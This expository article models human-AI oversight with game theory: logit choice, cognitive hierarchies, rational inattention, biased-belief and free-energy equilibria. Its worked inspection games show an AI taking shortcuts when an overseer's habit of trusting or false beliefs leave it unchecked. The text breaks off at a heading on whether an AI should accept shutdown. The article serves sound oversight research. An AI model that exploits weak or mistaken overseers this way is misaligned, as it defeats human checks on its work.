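# Modelling human-AI interaction when the two differ greatly in rationality and hold biased beliefs

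## What the models must represent: errors, limits of thought and wrong beliefs

Models of human-AI interaction use game theory and decision theory to describe what happens when a person and an AI system make choices that affect each other. In some of these models, the AI reasons much better than the person, and either may hold mistaken beliefs about the world or about the other. Researchers use these models to work out when oversight succeeds or fails. The overseer is the person, or weaker AI, that checks, judges or can stop a more capable AI. The models differ in how they represent the gap in rationality, in whose beliefs are wrong and how, and in the consequences for the overseer.

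Most of the modelling tools are older than the AI systems. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity of real organisms (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). The term means choosing as well as one can with limited time, memory, information or computing power. Machines have such limits too. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) argues that perfect rationality, which means maximising expected utility with every action, is unrealistic in most environments, and that designers should not build machines on the assumption that people have it.

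### Games and Nash equilibrium

Utility is a number that measures how much a player values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If utility equals the amount of money in euros, a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to 0.

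*Distance-based Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (Acar and Meir, 2020) defines a game as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. As an example with invented payoffs, suppose an AI does a piece of work either carefully or with a shortcut, while an overseer decides whether to check the work or trust it. Each cell lists the overseer's utility first.

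| | AI works carefully | AI takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| Overseer trusts | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as much expected utility as any other, given what the other player does. If the AI works carefully, the overseer's best response is to trust it, because checking would lower the overseer's expected utility. But if the overseer trusts, the AI's best response is to take a shortcut. The overseer's best response is then to check, and the AI's best response to checking is to work carefully again. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has no equilibrium in fixed actions, but it has one in mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to actions. In that equilibrium, the overseer checks one time in three and the AI works carefully half the time.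 A shortcut then gives the AI an expected utility of 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as careful work, and the overseer gets 1.5 from either action.

The equilibrium calculation doesn't take into account how well either player reasons, so replacing the AI with a far abler one that has the same actions and payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) separates the two assumptions behind the equilibrium: players respond rationally to their beliefs, and those beliefs match what the others actually do. Both assumptions are less realistic when the players are unequal, probably the second more so, since the AI may predict the person well while the person predicts the AI badly.

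These assumptions fail even when both players are human. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which enlarges the pot and gives the other player the same choice. If both reason backwards from the last turn, the first player should take at once. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) reports that fewer than 10% of first movers in laboratory experiments do so. People take earlier when thousands of dollars are at stake, so they do respond to incentives, but they still take much less often than the equilibrium predicts.

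### Noisy choice

Logit choice, which computer scientists often call Boltzmann choice, captures that imperfect response. A player picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). With two options the rule reduces to

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx)),

where x is the gap in expected utility between them. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow that gap. At β = 0 the player flips a coin. With a gap of 1, a player with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it 99% of the time. Expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones: at β = 1, widening the gap from 1 to 3 raises the 73% to 95%.

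The formula depends only on the product βx, so a utility gap of 2 with β = 1 gives 88%, as does a gap of 1 with β = 2. Doubling every utility therefore has the same effect as doubling β. Utilities have no natural unit, so "the human has β = 1 and the AI has β = 5" compares their rationality only if both utilities are measured on the same scale. If the human and AI share a goal, their shared utility function provides that scale. Otherwise the modeller has to choose one, for instance by setting the utility difference between each player's best and worst outcomes to 1, and the choice affects the answer.

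In a game, a noisy player also has to account for the noise of others. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium as a state in which every player makes noisy choices of this kind (logit choices in the standard version) and correctly expects the others to do so. They proved that one always exists, and that in the logit version it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the error goes to zero. In the checking game above, with β = 1 for both players, the overseer checks about 46% of the time, up from 33%, because noise moves its checking rate towards 50%. The AI then works carefully 59% of the time, up from 50%, because more frequent checks make shortcuts less rewarding.

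Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium can fit any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the unobserved errors. This raises the question of whether it can be tested. Goeree and colleagues reply that the proof depends on letting the errors differ systematically between options. If errors are independent and come from the same distribution for every option, as is usually assumed, a player with two options must choose the better one at least half the time. The reply seems sound, but it also means that under this assumption noise cannot explain why a person reliably picks the worse of two options, whatever the value of β.

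### Limited depth of reasoning

In the models of Camerer and colleagues, players think only a few steps ahead. A step-0 player picks at random, and every other player chooses the exact best response to the belief that everyone else thinks fewer steps ahead. Under the level-k rule, a step-k player expects all others to take k − 1 steps. Under the cognitive hierarchy rule, a step-k player expects a mixture of all the lower steps, in their true relative proportions. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, where τ is the average number of steps.

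Their standard illustration is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. In the only equilibrium, everyone names 0, but experimental groups average between 20 and 35. A step-0 player averages 50 and a step-1 player names 33. With τ = 1.5, a step-2 player expects a mix of step-0 and step-1 players and names about 27. Across nearly 100 games, values of τ between 1 and 2 fit the data.

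In the checking game, one more step of reasoning or a small change in the modelling rule can change the prediction about oversight. Under the level-k rule, a level-1 AI expects the overseer to check at random half the time. It works carefully, because it expects to earn 2 from careful work and 1.5 from a shortcut. A level-2 overseer foresees this and trusts the AI. A level-3 AI foresees the trust and takes the shortcut, which leaves the overseer with 0. Under the cognitive hierarchy rule with τ = 1.5, a step-3 AI still works carefully, because it expects the shallower overseers to check 34% of the time on average, just above the one-in-three rate at which a shortcut stops being the better choice.

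Nash equilibrium assumes that players have correct beliefs and best respond to them exactly. Quantal response equilibrium models noisy choices by dropping only exact best response, while the cognitive hierarchy models shallow thinking by dropping only correct beliefs. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) joins them in one framework where each player has a separate rationality parameter and a separate belief about everyone else's. In one version, players cannot imagine opponents above some level of skill, which may be their own. This version fits the worrying case of a human overseer facing a much stronger AI. The paper's experiments, all on people, gave significant evidence of such downward-looking beliefs in some games, although in most games the rival models fitted about equally well.

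### Costly information

Thinking and looking things up take effort, and a sensible person stops when the effort exceeds the gain. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to fully follow expected utility theory, even if computing it took more effort than the prize was worth.

To put a price on thought, modellers need a measure of how far it moves a player. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, which measures how far a probability distribution p lies from another, q:

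D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log[p(i)/q(i)].

The divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. Let q be the default policy, what the player does by habit, before any effort at thinking. Each unit of divergence from q subtracts 1/β from the player's utility.

A constructed example, using natural logarithms, shows the trade-off. Two options are worth 1 and 0, the default is a coin flip, and β = 1. Staying with the default yields 0.50. Picking the better option with certainty yields 1 minus a penalty of 0.69 for thought, which leaves 0.31. Picking it 73% of the time yields 0.73 minus a penalty of 0.11, which leaves 0.62, the highest possible net value. The logit rule gives this same 73%, so it describes the best a player can do when thinking is penalised.

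A default policy that favors one option biases choices toward it, because the general solution multiplies each option's default probability by exp(β × its utility) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose an overseer trusts the AI 90% of the time by habit, but checking now has a utility 1 higher than trusting. With β = 1, the overseer checks only 23% of the time; with β = 5, it checks 94% of the time. Free-energy equilibrium extends this trade-off between utility and habit to games in which each player has its own β and default policy.

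Rational inattention applies the same reasoning to the search for facts. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) review the theory, which grew out of work by the economist Christopher Sims, in *Rational Inattention*. The decision-maker first chooses what to find out and then acts on it, to maximise expected utility minus λ times the information processed. Information is measured as the average KL divergence between the belief after looking and the belief before. λ corresponds to 1/β, although writers on quantal response often use λ for β itself. Doubling all utilities has the same effect as halving λ.

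Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that when gathering information takes effort, the best strategy is a logit rule with extra weight on options that looked good beforehand. If all the options looked alike beforehand, the weights cancel and the ordinary logit formula remains. The weights change with prior beliefs, the stakes and the effort needed to gather information. For example, an employer interviewing an applicant of unknown quality chooses how hard to probe, and with a strong enough prior opinion decides without asking anything. By the same logic, an overseer who regards faults as very unlikely may reasonably stop looking for them, though whether that is harmless depends on whether the prior is right.

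### A wrong world model

A world model is a player's probabilistic beliefs about how the world works, what the player will observe and what others will do. A player may choose without error, think deeply and gather facts without effort, and still go wrong because none of the versions of the world it can consider is true.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define where such a player ends up. Each player has a set of candidate models, labelled by a parameter θ, and the truth need not be among them. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given its belief, and the belief rests entirely on the candidates that fit best, meaning those with the smallest

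Σ p(s) σ(x|s) D(Q(·|s,x) ‖ Q_θ(·|s,x)).

The sum runs over signals s and actions x. Q is the true distribution of consequences, Q_θ is the candidate's distribution, p(s) is the probability of the signal, and σ(x|s) is the probability that the player then takes action x. The sum gives more weight to situations that the player's own behaviour brings about often, so the player's actions affect which error it settles into. If the candidates include the truth and the data identify one of them, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium.

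In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the instructor's comments have no effect. The instructor, however, believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of praise or of criticism. Suppose the instructor begins by praising above-average performances and criticising the rest. The praised performances average 0.80 and the ones that follow them average 0, so the best-fitting effect of praise is −0.80. By the same arithmetic, the best-fitting effect of criticism is +0.80. The instructor concludes that criticism works and begins to criticise slightly above-average students too. Observing more students would not correct this mistake. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of players who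 learn in this way settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

Beliefs can also stay wrong because the error benefits whoever holds it. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, give each player a distortion function that turns the opponent's actual strategy into the one the player believes in. In equilibrium, each player best-responds to its distorted belief, and neither could gain by having a different distortion. For example, if two partners' efforts reinforce each other and each overrates the other's effort, both work harder than accurate beliefs would justify. Heller and Winter also prove that every game has such an equilibrium in which one player holds a fixed belief, whatever the opponent does, while the other sees accurately and adapts. The player with the fixed belief then gets the same advantage as someone who could commit to a strategy in advance. The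 better-informed side therefore does not always do better, but this result requires the biased player to be committed to its bias and the other player to be able to recognise it.

### Random error and biased belief are different faults

A biased belief departs systematically from the truth, whereas random error scatters choices around what the player believes to be best. A single mistake can look the same in either case, but the remedies differ. Suppose checking is worth 1 more than trusting, and one overseer knows this while another believes trusting is worth 1 more. With β = 1, the accurate overseer checks 73% of the time and the mistaken one 27%. With β = 5, the figures are 99% and less than 1%. Greater rationality, in the sense of a higher β, therefore makes the mistaken overseer choose wrongly more often. Higher stakes have the same effect if the mistaken belief grows in proportion,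 because they enter the formula in the same way as β.

Pooling the judgments of several raters removes the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is looking for ways to correct for the faults of human raters whose judgments train AI models. *Cognitive Science*, a page of AISI's research agenda, lists limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs and systematic cognitive biases among these faults, and proposes to study pooling as one remedy. If 101 independent raters each pick the better answer 73% of the time, their majority is almost always right, but if a shared false belief lowers each rater's accuracy to 27%, their majority is almost always wrong.

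### Seeing only signals

A player under partial observability sees only signals of the true state. For example, an overseer may read a test report but not the code it covers, and an AI may have to guess what a person wants from their remarks. Either can respond by information-seeking, that is, by acting to learn more before deciding, even though this takes time or other resources.

For a single decision-maker, the value of information is the expected utility of deciding after the signal minus the expected utility of deciding without it:

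E_s[max_a E(u(a) | s)] − max_a E(u(a)),

where s is the signal and a the action. Rational inattention, in the two-stage form that Matějka and McKay use, amounts to choosing the signal for which this value most exceeds the price. The value is never negative, because a lone decision-maker can always ignore what it learns. In a game that guarantee lapses, since others may react to what a player knows.

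In another constructed example, an overseer can accept a piece of AI work, which yields 10 if it is sound and −10 if it is flawed, or reject it for 0. The work is sound with probability 0.7, so accepting it unchecked yields 4 on average. A test that gives the right verdict 80% of the time raises this to 5, a gain of 1, because the overseer can reject work that fails. An overseer who wrongly believes the probability is 0.9 would accept the work even after a failed test, so the test appears to have no value. This overseer would not give up any payoff to run the test, and so loses evidence that might have corrected the belief.

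### What "more capable" could mean

How to describe the gap between the two players is an open question in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One approach, scalable oversight, would use a series of AI models to align and monitor progressively more capable ones. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, another page of the same agenda, asks how to model "more capable" or "more intelligent" within that scheme, and whether any interpretation of these terms would, if true, make the scheme harder or even impossible.

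In much existing work, including theory about debate between AI systems, bounded rationality means limited computation. AISI asks whether other accounts of bounded rationality would lead to different equilibria. It suggests paying particular attention to cases where both sides are bounded but the principal, who delegates the work and must oversee it, is much more bounded. Its cited model is complexity theory's proof systems, in which a weaker verifier checks the claims of a stronger prover.

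A more capable AI might have a higher β, reason more steps ahead, use fewer resources to get information or have a more accurate world model. It can have some of these advantages without the others. An AI with a very high β and a false model of its overseer would make the same mistake about that person almost every time.

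## One model with a separate rationality level for each player

People and AI systems can differ in how reliably they pick the better option, in their habits and in their beliefs. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes a game-theoretic framework with a separate setting for each of these, and offers it as a way to study human-AI interaction. The framework rests on a model of a single decision-maker from another 2024 workshop paper, *Path Divergence Objective* (Gavenčiak, Hyland and colleagues). Hyland's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), combines the two and adds a model of people who believe what suits them.

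Earlier work also gave each player its own β. Rogers and colleagues did so for noisy choice, and *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents* (2022) gave each agent its own limit on how far it could move from a prior policy, so an agent with β = 0 follows that policy. The newer framework adds a world model for each player, which may be false, and covers multi-step games in which players see only part of what is happening.

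### Why departing from a default has a price

The framework measures the effort of thinking by KL divergence from a default. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives this measure from three assumptions about the effort needed to narrow down a set of possibilities. The effort depends only on the probability of the result, it is greater for less probable results, and narrowing in two stages takes as much total effort as narrowing in one. Only functions of the form −(1/β) log p, where p is the probability of the result, satisfy all three assumptions. Going from eight equally likely options to one therefore takes three times as much effort as going from two to one.

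The physical analogy is a gas molecule in a box. Pushing it into a smaller part of the box takes work proportional to −log p, where p is that part's share of the volume. A coin, a door and a train can each store one bit of information, but turning a train round takes far more work than turning a coin over. The argument therefore shows that the work is proportional to −log p, but the constant of proportionality, 1/β, has to be found for each decision-maker.

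A player with default p₀ then chooses the distribution p that maximises

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)],

and the solution is the logit rule weighted by the default, p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)). A negative β would describe someone who seeks out the worst option. Ortega and Braun point out that the formula can also describe beliefs about events outside the player's control. There, a large positive β produces an extreme optimist, who expects only the best possible outcome.

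### From expected utility to a distance

The Path Divergence Objective extends this trade-off from single choices to whole histories. A history h lists every state of the world, observation and action from start to finish. Q(h) is the probability that the agent's model assigns to a history, including the agent's own policy, and Q₀(h) is the probability under its default model and default policy. Hyland starts from an agent that maximises

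E_Q[U(h)] − (1/β) D(Q‖Q₀).

The next step turns utilities into probabilities. The preference model P̃ assigns each history the probability

P̃(h) = exp(βU(h)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(βU(h)) over all histories. Solving for utility gives U(h) = (1/β)[log P̃(h) + log Z]. Substituting this into the agent's problem, multiplying by β and dropping the constant log Z leaves

E_Q[log P̃(h)] − E_Q[log Q(h)] + E_Q[log Q₀(h)],

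which the agent maximises. Reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise:

G = D(Q‖P̃) − E_Q[log Q₀(h)].

This is the Path Divergence Objective. Its first term is the distance between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, and its second penalises histories that are improbable under the default. If the agent can choose freely among histories and its default makes them all equally likely, the second term is constant, so the agent does best by matching Q to P̃. This recovers ordinary logit choice, as expected, because the derivation only rewrites the original problem.

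If the agent could choose all of Q, it could lower G by expecting good luck, like Ortega and Braun's optimist. Hyland rules this out for most of the analysis by fixing the agent's beliefs about the environment and letting only the policy vary. The belief terms in Q and Q₀ then cancel, and the penalty for thinking becomes the divergence between the chosen policy and the default one, summed over all steps. The agent can find its best policy by working backwards from the last step, making a logit choice at each step. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps.

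### Curiosity, reward and good intentions

Under one condition, the distance D(Q‖P̃) splits into three parts. Let s, o and a stand for the full sequences of hidden states, observations and actions. Then

D(Q‖P̃) = −E[D(Q(s|o,a) ‖ Q(s|a))] + E[D(Q(o|s,a) ‖ P̃(o|a))] + D(Q(a) ‖ P̃(a)).

- Epistemic value, the part with the minus sign, is the amount the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. More of it lowers G.
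- Pragmatic value is the name Hyland gives to the mismatch between the observations the agent expects and those it prefers, so here a smaller number is better.
- The intention-behaviour gap is the distance between what the agent will do and what it would prefer itself to do. A reviewer who would like to read every line of a program but skims it has such a gap.

The condition P̃(s|o,a) = Q(s|o,a) requires the preference model and the agent's beliefs to agree about the hidden states, given the same observations and actions. Hyland interprets this as saying that the agent cares only about what it observes and does, but the condition seems stricter than that. If utility ignores hidden states, the formula for P̃ spreads probability evenly over them, whereas an agent that has just learned the true state puts all its probability on that state. How the probability is spread doesn't affect the agent's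 choices, however, because the agent minimises the same G either way.

For the same reason, the epistemic term does not reward curiosity. With beliefs about the environment fixed, G still ranks policies by expected utility minus a penalty for leaving the default, so information matters only if it leads to better choices later.

### The price of a cue

Hyland demonstrates the model in a T-maze, a standard setting for studying information-seeking. One arm holds a reward of +1 and another holds a punishment of −4, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A third arm holds a cue that reveals where the reward is, and visiting it carries a penalty of C. The agent has two moves.

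A perfect maximiser compares three plans. Visiting the cue and then the rewarded arm yields 1 − C. Doing nothing yields 0. Trying an arm at random and using the second move to go to the rewarded arm yields 2 half the time and −3 the other half, or −0.5 on average. The maximiser therefore visits the cue if C is below 1 and does nothing if C is higher.

Agents approach this pattern gradually as β increases. The following figures are constructed for the maze, with four possible moves in each round and an even default. When C = 0.5, an agent with β = 1 goes to the cue first 40% of the time. With β = 4 it does so 84% of the time, and with β = 16 almost always. When C = 1.2, doing nothing is best, but agents with β = 1 and β = 4 still go to the cue first about 26% of the time, close to the 25% of a random mover, compared with 4% for β = 16. A limited agent can therefore skip the cue when it is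 worth visiting, or visit it when doing nothing would be better.

Hyland also measures how much control each agent exerts over its moves. A fully determined plan takes 4 bits relative to random movement, 2 for each choice among four moves. When C is exactly 1, the maximiser needs only 3 bits, because buying the cue and doing nothing are equally good and it can choose between them at random.

Two other agents in the comparison come from active inference, a theory of perception and action with roots in neuroscience. They minimise expected free energy. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) splits this quantity into the expected gain in information and the expected match between observations and preferences, so the agents value information in its own right. The basic agent stops visiting the cue once C exceeds the information term, whether or not a visit would still increase its net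 reward. The "sophisticated" agent, which evaluates its plans recursively, keeps visiting the cue between C = 1 and C = 1.5, even though it would do better by doing nothing and getting 0. Above 1.5 it enters an arm at random to find out where the reward is, and averages −0.5. The cue plan also yields −0.5 at C = 1.5, so this agent appears to switch to whichever way of finding out loses less reward.

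Kuhn shows that expected-utility agents can value information in the T-maze, which supporters of active inference have used to argue the opposite. In one version, the agent cannot leave an arm once it has entered and the payoffs are +1 and −1. Guessing is worth 0 on average and looking at the cue first is worth 1, so an expected-utility maximiser looks. In another version, the agent can correct a wrong turn, and guessing yields 0 or 2 while the cue yields a sure 1. A risk-neutral maximiser is then indifferent, and a risk-averse one prefers the cue. Information-seeking alone is therefore no evidence for the Path Divergence Objective over standard decision theory. The objective's distinctive prediction is that information-seeking becomes gradually less reliable as β falls.

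### Free-energy equilibrium

With several players, each has its own utility function, world model, default policy πi⁰ and rationality parameter βi, and therefore its own objective Gi. A free-energy equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no player can lower its Gi by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

Gi(πi, π₋i) ≤ Gi(π′i, π₋i) for every player i and every alternative policy π′i,

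where π₋i stands for the policies of all the other players. Hyland also defines a version in which the players coordinate through a shared random signal and can opt out only before the game starts.

If each player acts only once, the equilibrium takes a simple form:

πi(a) ∝ πi⁰(a) exp(βi ui(a)),

where ui(a) is the expected utility of action a given what the others do. With even defaults this is a quantal response equilibrium in which players may have different values of β. As every βi grows without limit, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, provided that each default gives every action some probability. An action with a default probability of zero would be infinitely costly to take, so no amount of rationality could bring the player to consider it.

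Hyland proves that a free-energy equilibrium always exists in one-shot games. It is still an open question whether one exists in every partially observable game with several steps. The thesis attributes the difficulty partly to an infinite-dimensional space of policies. But the games it formally covers have finitely many steps, actions and observations, so each player has finitely many situations to plan for. A proof may therefore be easier for these games than for games that never end.

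The larger gap concerns beliefs. *Free-Energy Equilibria* says its framework can represent biased or incorrect world models, and the definition does allow a player's model to be false. But the theorems that link the new equilibria to the older ones assume that everyone knows the rules of the game and everyone's utilities and policies. They also hold beliefs fixed, so no player learns about the environment or revises its view of the others. These assumptions are the ones most likely to fail when a human oversees a far more capable AI.

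### An inspection game

A constructed example shows what the separate rationality levels do. A human either checks an AI's work or trusts it, and the AI either works carefully or takes a shortcut. An unchecked shortcut now does real damage. Each cell gives the human's utility first.

| | AI works carefully | AI takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Human trusts | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |

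Let s be the probability that the AI takes a shortcut and c the probability that the human checks. The human's expected payoff is 3s − 1 higher from checking than from trusting, so checking is better when the AI takes shortcuts more than a third of the time. The AI's expected payoff is 1 − 2c higher from a shortcut than from careful work, so a shortcut is better when the human checks less than half the time. In the Nash equilibrium, the AI takes shortcuts a third of the time, the human checks half the time, and the human's average payoff is 0.67.

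Now let β be 1 for the human and 10 for the AI, with even defaults. The equilibrium solves two equations together:

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3s − 1))) and s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(1 − 2c))).

The solution is s = 0.37 and c = 0.53. These values of β somewhat overstate the gap in rationality, because the human's payoffs span 4 units and the AI's only 2. If each player's best and worst outcomes differed by 1, the same behaviour would correspond to β = 4 for the human and β = 20 for the AI.

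The table compares this overseer with others who face the same AI. Some trust by habit, with a default of checking only 10% of the time. Others have a default of checking half the time but wrongly believe that the AI takes shortcuts 10% of the time, and they never update that belief. The AI responds to how often the human actually checks.

| Overseer | Human's β | Shortcuts | Checks | Human's payoff |
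|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, even default | 1 | 37% | 53% | 0.58 |
| Accurate belief, even default | 10 | 34% | 53% | 0.66 |
| Accurate belief, habit of trusting | 1 | 91% | 38% | −0.97 |
| Accurate belief, habit of trusting | 10 | 41% | 52% | 0.48 |
| False belief, even default | 1 | 97% | 33% | −1.24 |
| False belief, even default | 10 | nearly 100% | 0.1% | −2.00 |

Limited rationality does little harm to an overseer with accurate beliefs and no strong habit, since raising β from 1 to 10 adds only 0.08 to the payoff. The habit of trusting does much more harm. At β = 1, an overseer with this habit knows that the AI takes shortcuts 91% of the time but still checks only 38% of the time, because overriding the habit takes effort. More time or computing power for thinking would help, since the payoff recovers to 0.48 at β = 10.

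The pattern reverses when the overseer holds the false belief, and greater rationality makes oversight worse. At β = 1, the overseer's choices are noisy, which provides some protection because they check a third of the time despite seeing no reason to. At β = 10, the overseer acts consistently on the belief, almost never checks, and receives nearly the worst possible payoff. Giving such an overseer more time to think, without new evidence about the AI, would therefore be a mistake.

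The effect of the AI's rationality depends on the overseer, because a more rational AI is easier to deter but also quicker to exploit a weakness. If the AI's β falls from 10 to 1, the accurate overseer with β = 1 and an even default earns 0.40 instead of 0.58, because a noisier AI takes shortcuts even when they don't benefit it. The overseer with β = 1 and a habit of trusting earns −0.35 instead of −0.97, because a noisier AI takes less advantage of the lack of checks.

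All these overseers decide each time whether to check. If an overseer were instead bound by a rule to check 70% of the time, and the AI knew this, the AI would take shortcuts less than 2% of the time and the overseer's payoff would be 1.27, about twice the best in the table. The rule works because the overseer can't stop checking once the AI behaves well. The overseer doesn't need accurate beliefs or good reasoning in the moment, but someone must have chosen a suitable rate beforehand.

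### Where a convenient belief might come from

The game takes the false belief as given. Hyland offers a separate model of how such beliefs arise, in which people weigh evidence against what they would like to believe and against the effort of changing their minds. After an observation o, a person with prior belief p adopts the belief q that maximises

Σ c_s q(s) + α E_q[log p(o|s)] − λ D(q‖p).

The number c_s measures how pleasant or useful it is to believe that the true state is s. The weight α measures how much the person cares about explaining the evidence, and λ is the price of changing beliefs, much as 1/β is the price of changing behaviour. The solution is

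q(s) ∝ p(s) · p(o|s)^(α/λ) · exp(c_s/λ).

With no preferred belief and α = λ = 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. In the limit of infinite λ, the person never changes their mind.

In another constructed example, an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI took a shortcut. The work then fails a test, which is four times as likely after a shortcut as after careful work. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a shortcut to 63%. But an overseer with α = λ = 1 who wants the work to be sound, with c_s = 1.5 for that state and 0 for the other, ends up at 28%. Checking is worthwhile in the inspection game only when this probability is above one third, so this overseer would lean towards trusting the AI even though its work had just failed a test.

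A colleague with the same prior and evidence, but an equally strong wish to find fault, ends up at 88%. This is attitude polarisation, one of the patterns that Hyland reproduces in simulation. If λ rises to 10 for both, they end up at 30% and 36%, which are close together but barely changed by the test. If α rises to 10 as well, they reach 60% and 67%, near the correct answer. Overseers can therefore agree because they used the evidence well or because they were both reluctant to use it.

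Hyland also simulates a person who chooses which of two pieces of evidence to look at. One supports the person's preferred belief but would require a large change of mind, while the other contradicts it but would require only a small one. The person picks the supporting evidence when λ is low, meaning that beliefs are easy to change, and switches to the contradicting evidence above some value of λ. If the supporting evidence also requires the smaller change, the person always picks it. This last case may be common in oversight, where reports of sound work both please the overseer and match the overseer's expectations.

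These simulations show that the model can produce familiar biases, but not that it describes people accurately, and Hyland notes that the empirical work remains to be done. The belief model is also separate from the equilibrium model. The theorems on free-energy equilibrium hold beliefs fixed, so no result yet establishes what happens when an AI's conduct and a human's motivated beliefs affect each other.

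### How well the framework fits people

Researchers cannot observe β directly, so they infer it from choices, and the same choices can fit several explanations. For example, the overseer with β = 1 and a habit of trusting checks 38% of the time when the AI takes shortcuts 91% of the time. An overseer with β = 1, an even default and a false belief that the AI takes shortcuts 18% of the time would check equally often. More thought helps the first overseer but harms the second. If the default is left free, then for any β, some default will match any one-shot behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability. Haile and colleagues identified a similar problem in quantal response equilibrium.

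An experiment could distinguish the two overseers by changing the stakes. If the human's payoffs doubled while the AI kept taking shortcuts 91% of the time, the overseer with the habit would check 78% of the time and the one with the false belief 28%. This prediction assumes that β and the default stay the same when the stakes change. It also takes the default as given. Hyland leaves open how defaults form, beyond suggesting that people get used to the incentives around them and turn their responses into habits.

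The assumption that thinking has a fixed cost of 1/β per unit of divergence also looks doubtful. In *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) ran four experiments on a closely related measure, the amount of information a person's actions carry about the situation they face. In one, 97 people learned which of four keys to press for each of four images, with pauses of different lengths between trials. Others varied the number of images or the size of the reward. A quadratic cost fitted the results best, meaning that each additional bit of information was harder than the one before. This finding is more tentative than the behavioural results because the researchers planned their tests of behaviour in advance but chose the cost models afterwards. If it holds, a β estimated on easy tasks will overstate how well the same person does on hard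 ones, such as checking complicated AI work.

The most direct challenge comes from research on the questions people ask. In *People seek easily interpretable information* (Cheyette, Callaway and colleagues, 2023), people played Mastermind, in which they had to guess a hidden code of four digits, each from 1 to 4. After each guess, they learned how many digits were in the right place and how many were in the code but in the wrong place. The 31 people in the analysis took 7.6 guesses on average in the games they solved. An optimal program needs 3.8, and a program that guesses at random until only one code is possible needs 4.9. People's guesses were on average 0.25 bits less informative than random ones, and even those who thought for more than 30 seconds did no better than random.

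Low β cannot easily account for this. An agent with an even default and any β above zero leans towards guesses that are worth more to it, so it should do at least as well as chance if it can make full use of the answers. People apparently can't make full use of them. When Cheyette and colleagues gave players half-finished games, players needed 6.7 more guesses to finish if the earlier guesses had been chosen for maximum information, but only 4.3 if they had been chosen to give simple answers, even though about twice as many codes were still possible. In another experiment, players chose between the two kinds of guess, and their preference for the simpler kind rose from about 55% to 74% over ten games. Players who always chose the simpler kind went on to solve the game 72% of the time, against 31% for those who never did.

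*Representational constraints shape human information-seeking* (Cheyette et al., 2025) extended this work to six experiments with two strategy games. People again made queries that were objectively uninformative but efficient given how much they could mentally represent, and with experience they increasingly preferred simpler ones. The Path Divergence Objective has no term for this limit on representation. Its agents are penalised for changing their policy but draw perfect conclusions from whatever they observe, and Hyland lists the lack of a penalty for inference among the model's limitations. A default that favours simple questions could reproduce the behaviour, but it wouldn't explain why those questions help people solve the game. For an overseer, the best test of an AI's work may be one that yields less information but in a form the overseer can use.

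Other evidence supports the general idea that people limit their mental effort. *Cognitive cost and information gain trade off in a large-scale number guessing game* analysed 380,000 guesses from a game played on Amazon's Alexa. Players' guesses were further from the most informative one when they had more to remember and more arithmetic to do, which fits any model in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of finding it.

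However, some errors come from misunderstanding. In *Uncertainty-Based Reasoning Constrains Human Information Demand*, people chose between two questions in a simple task that gave them all they needed to identify the more informative one. A substantial minority consistently preferred the less informative question, apparently because they misunderstood how uncertainty relates to informativeness. Without outside feedback, poor strategies became more entrenched over time. In the framework's terms, these people have a false world model, which a higher β would not correct.

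## Should an AI let a fallible human switch it off?

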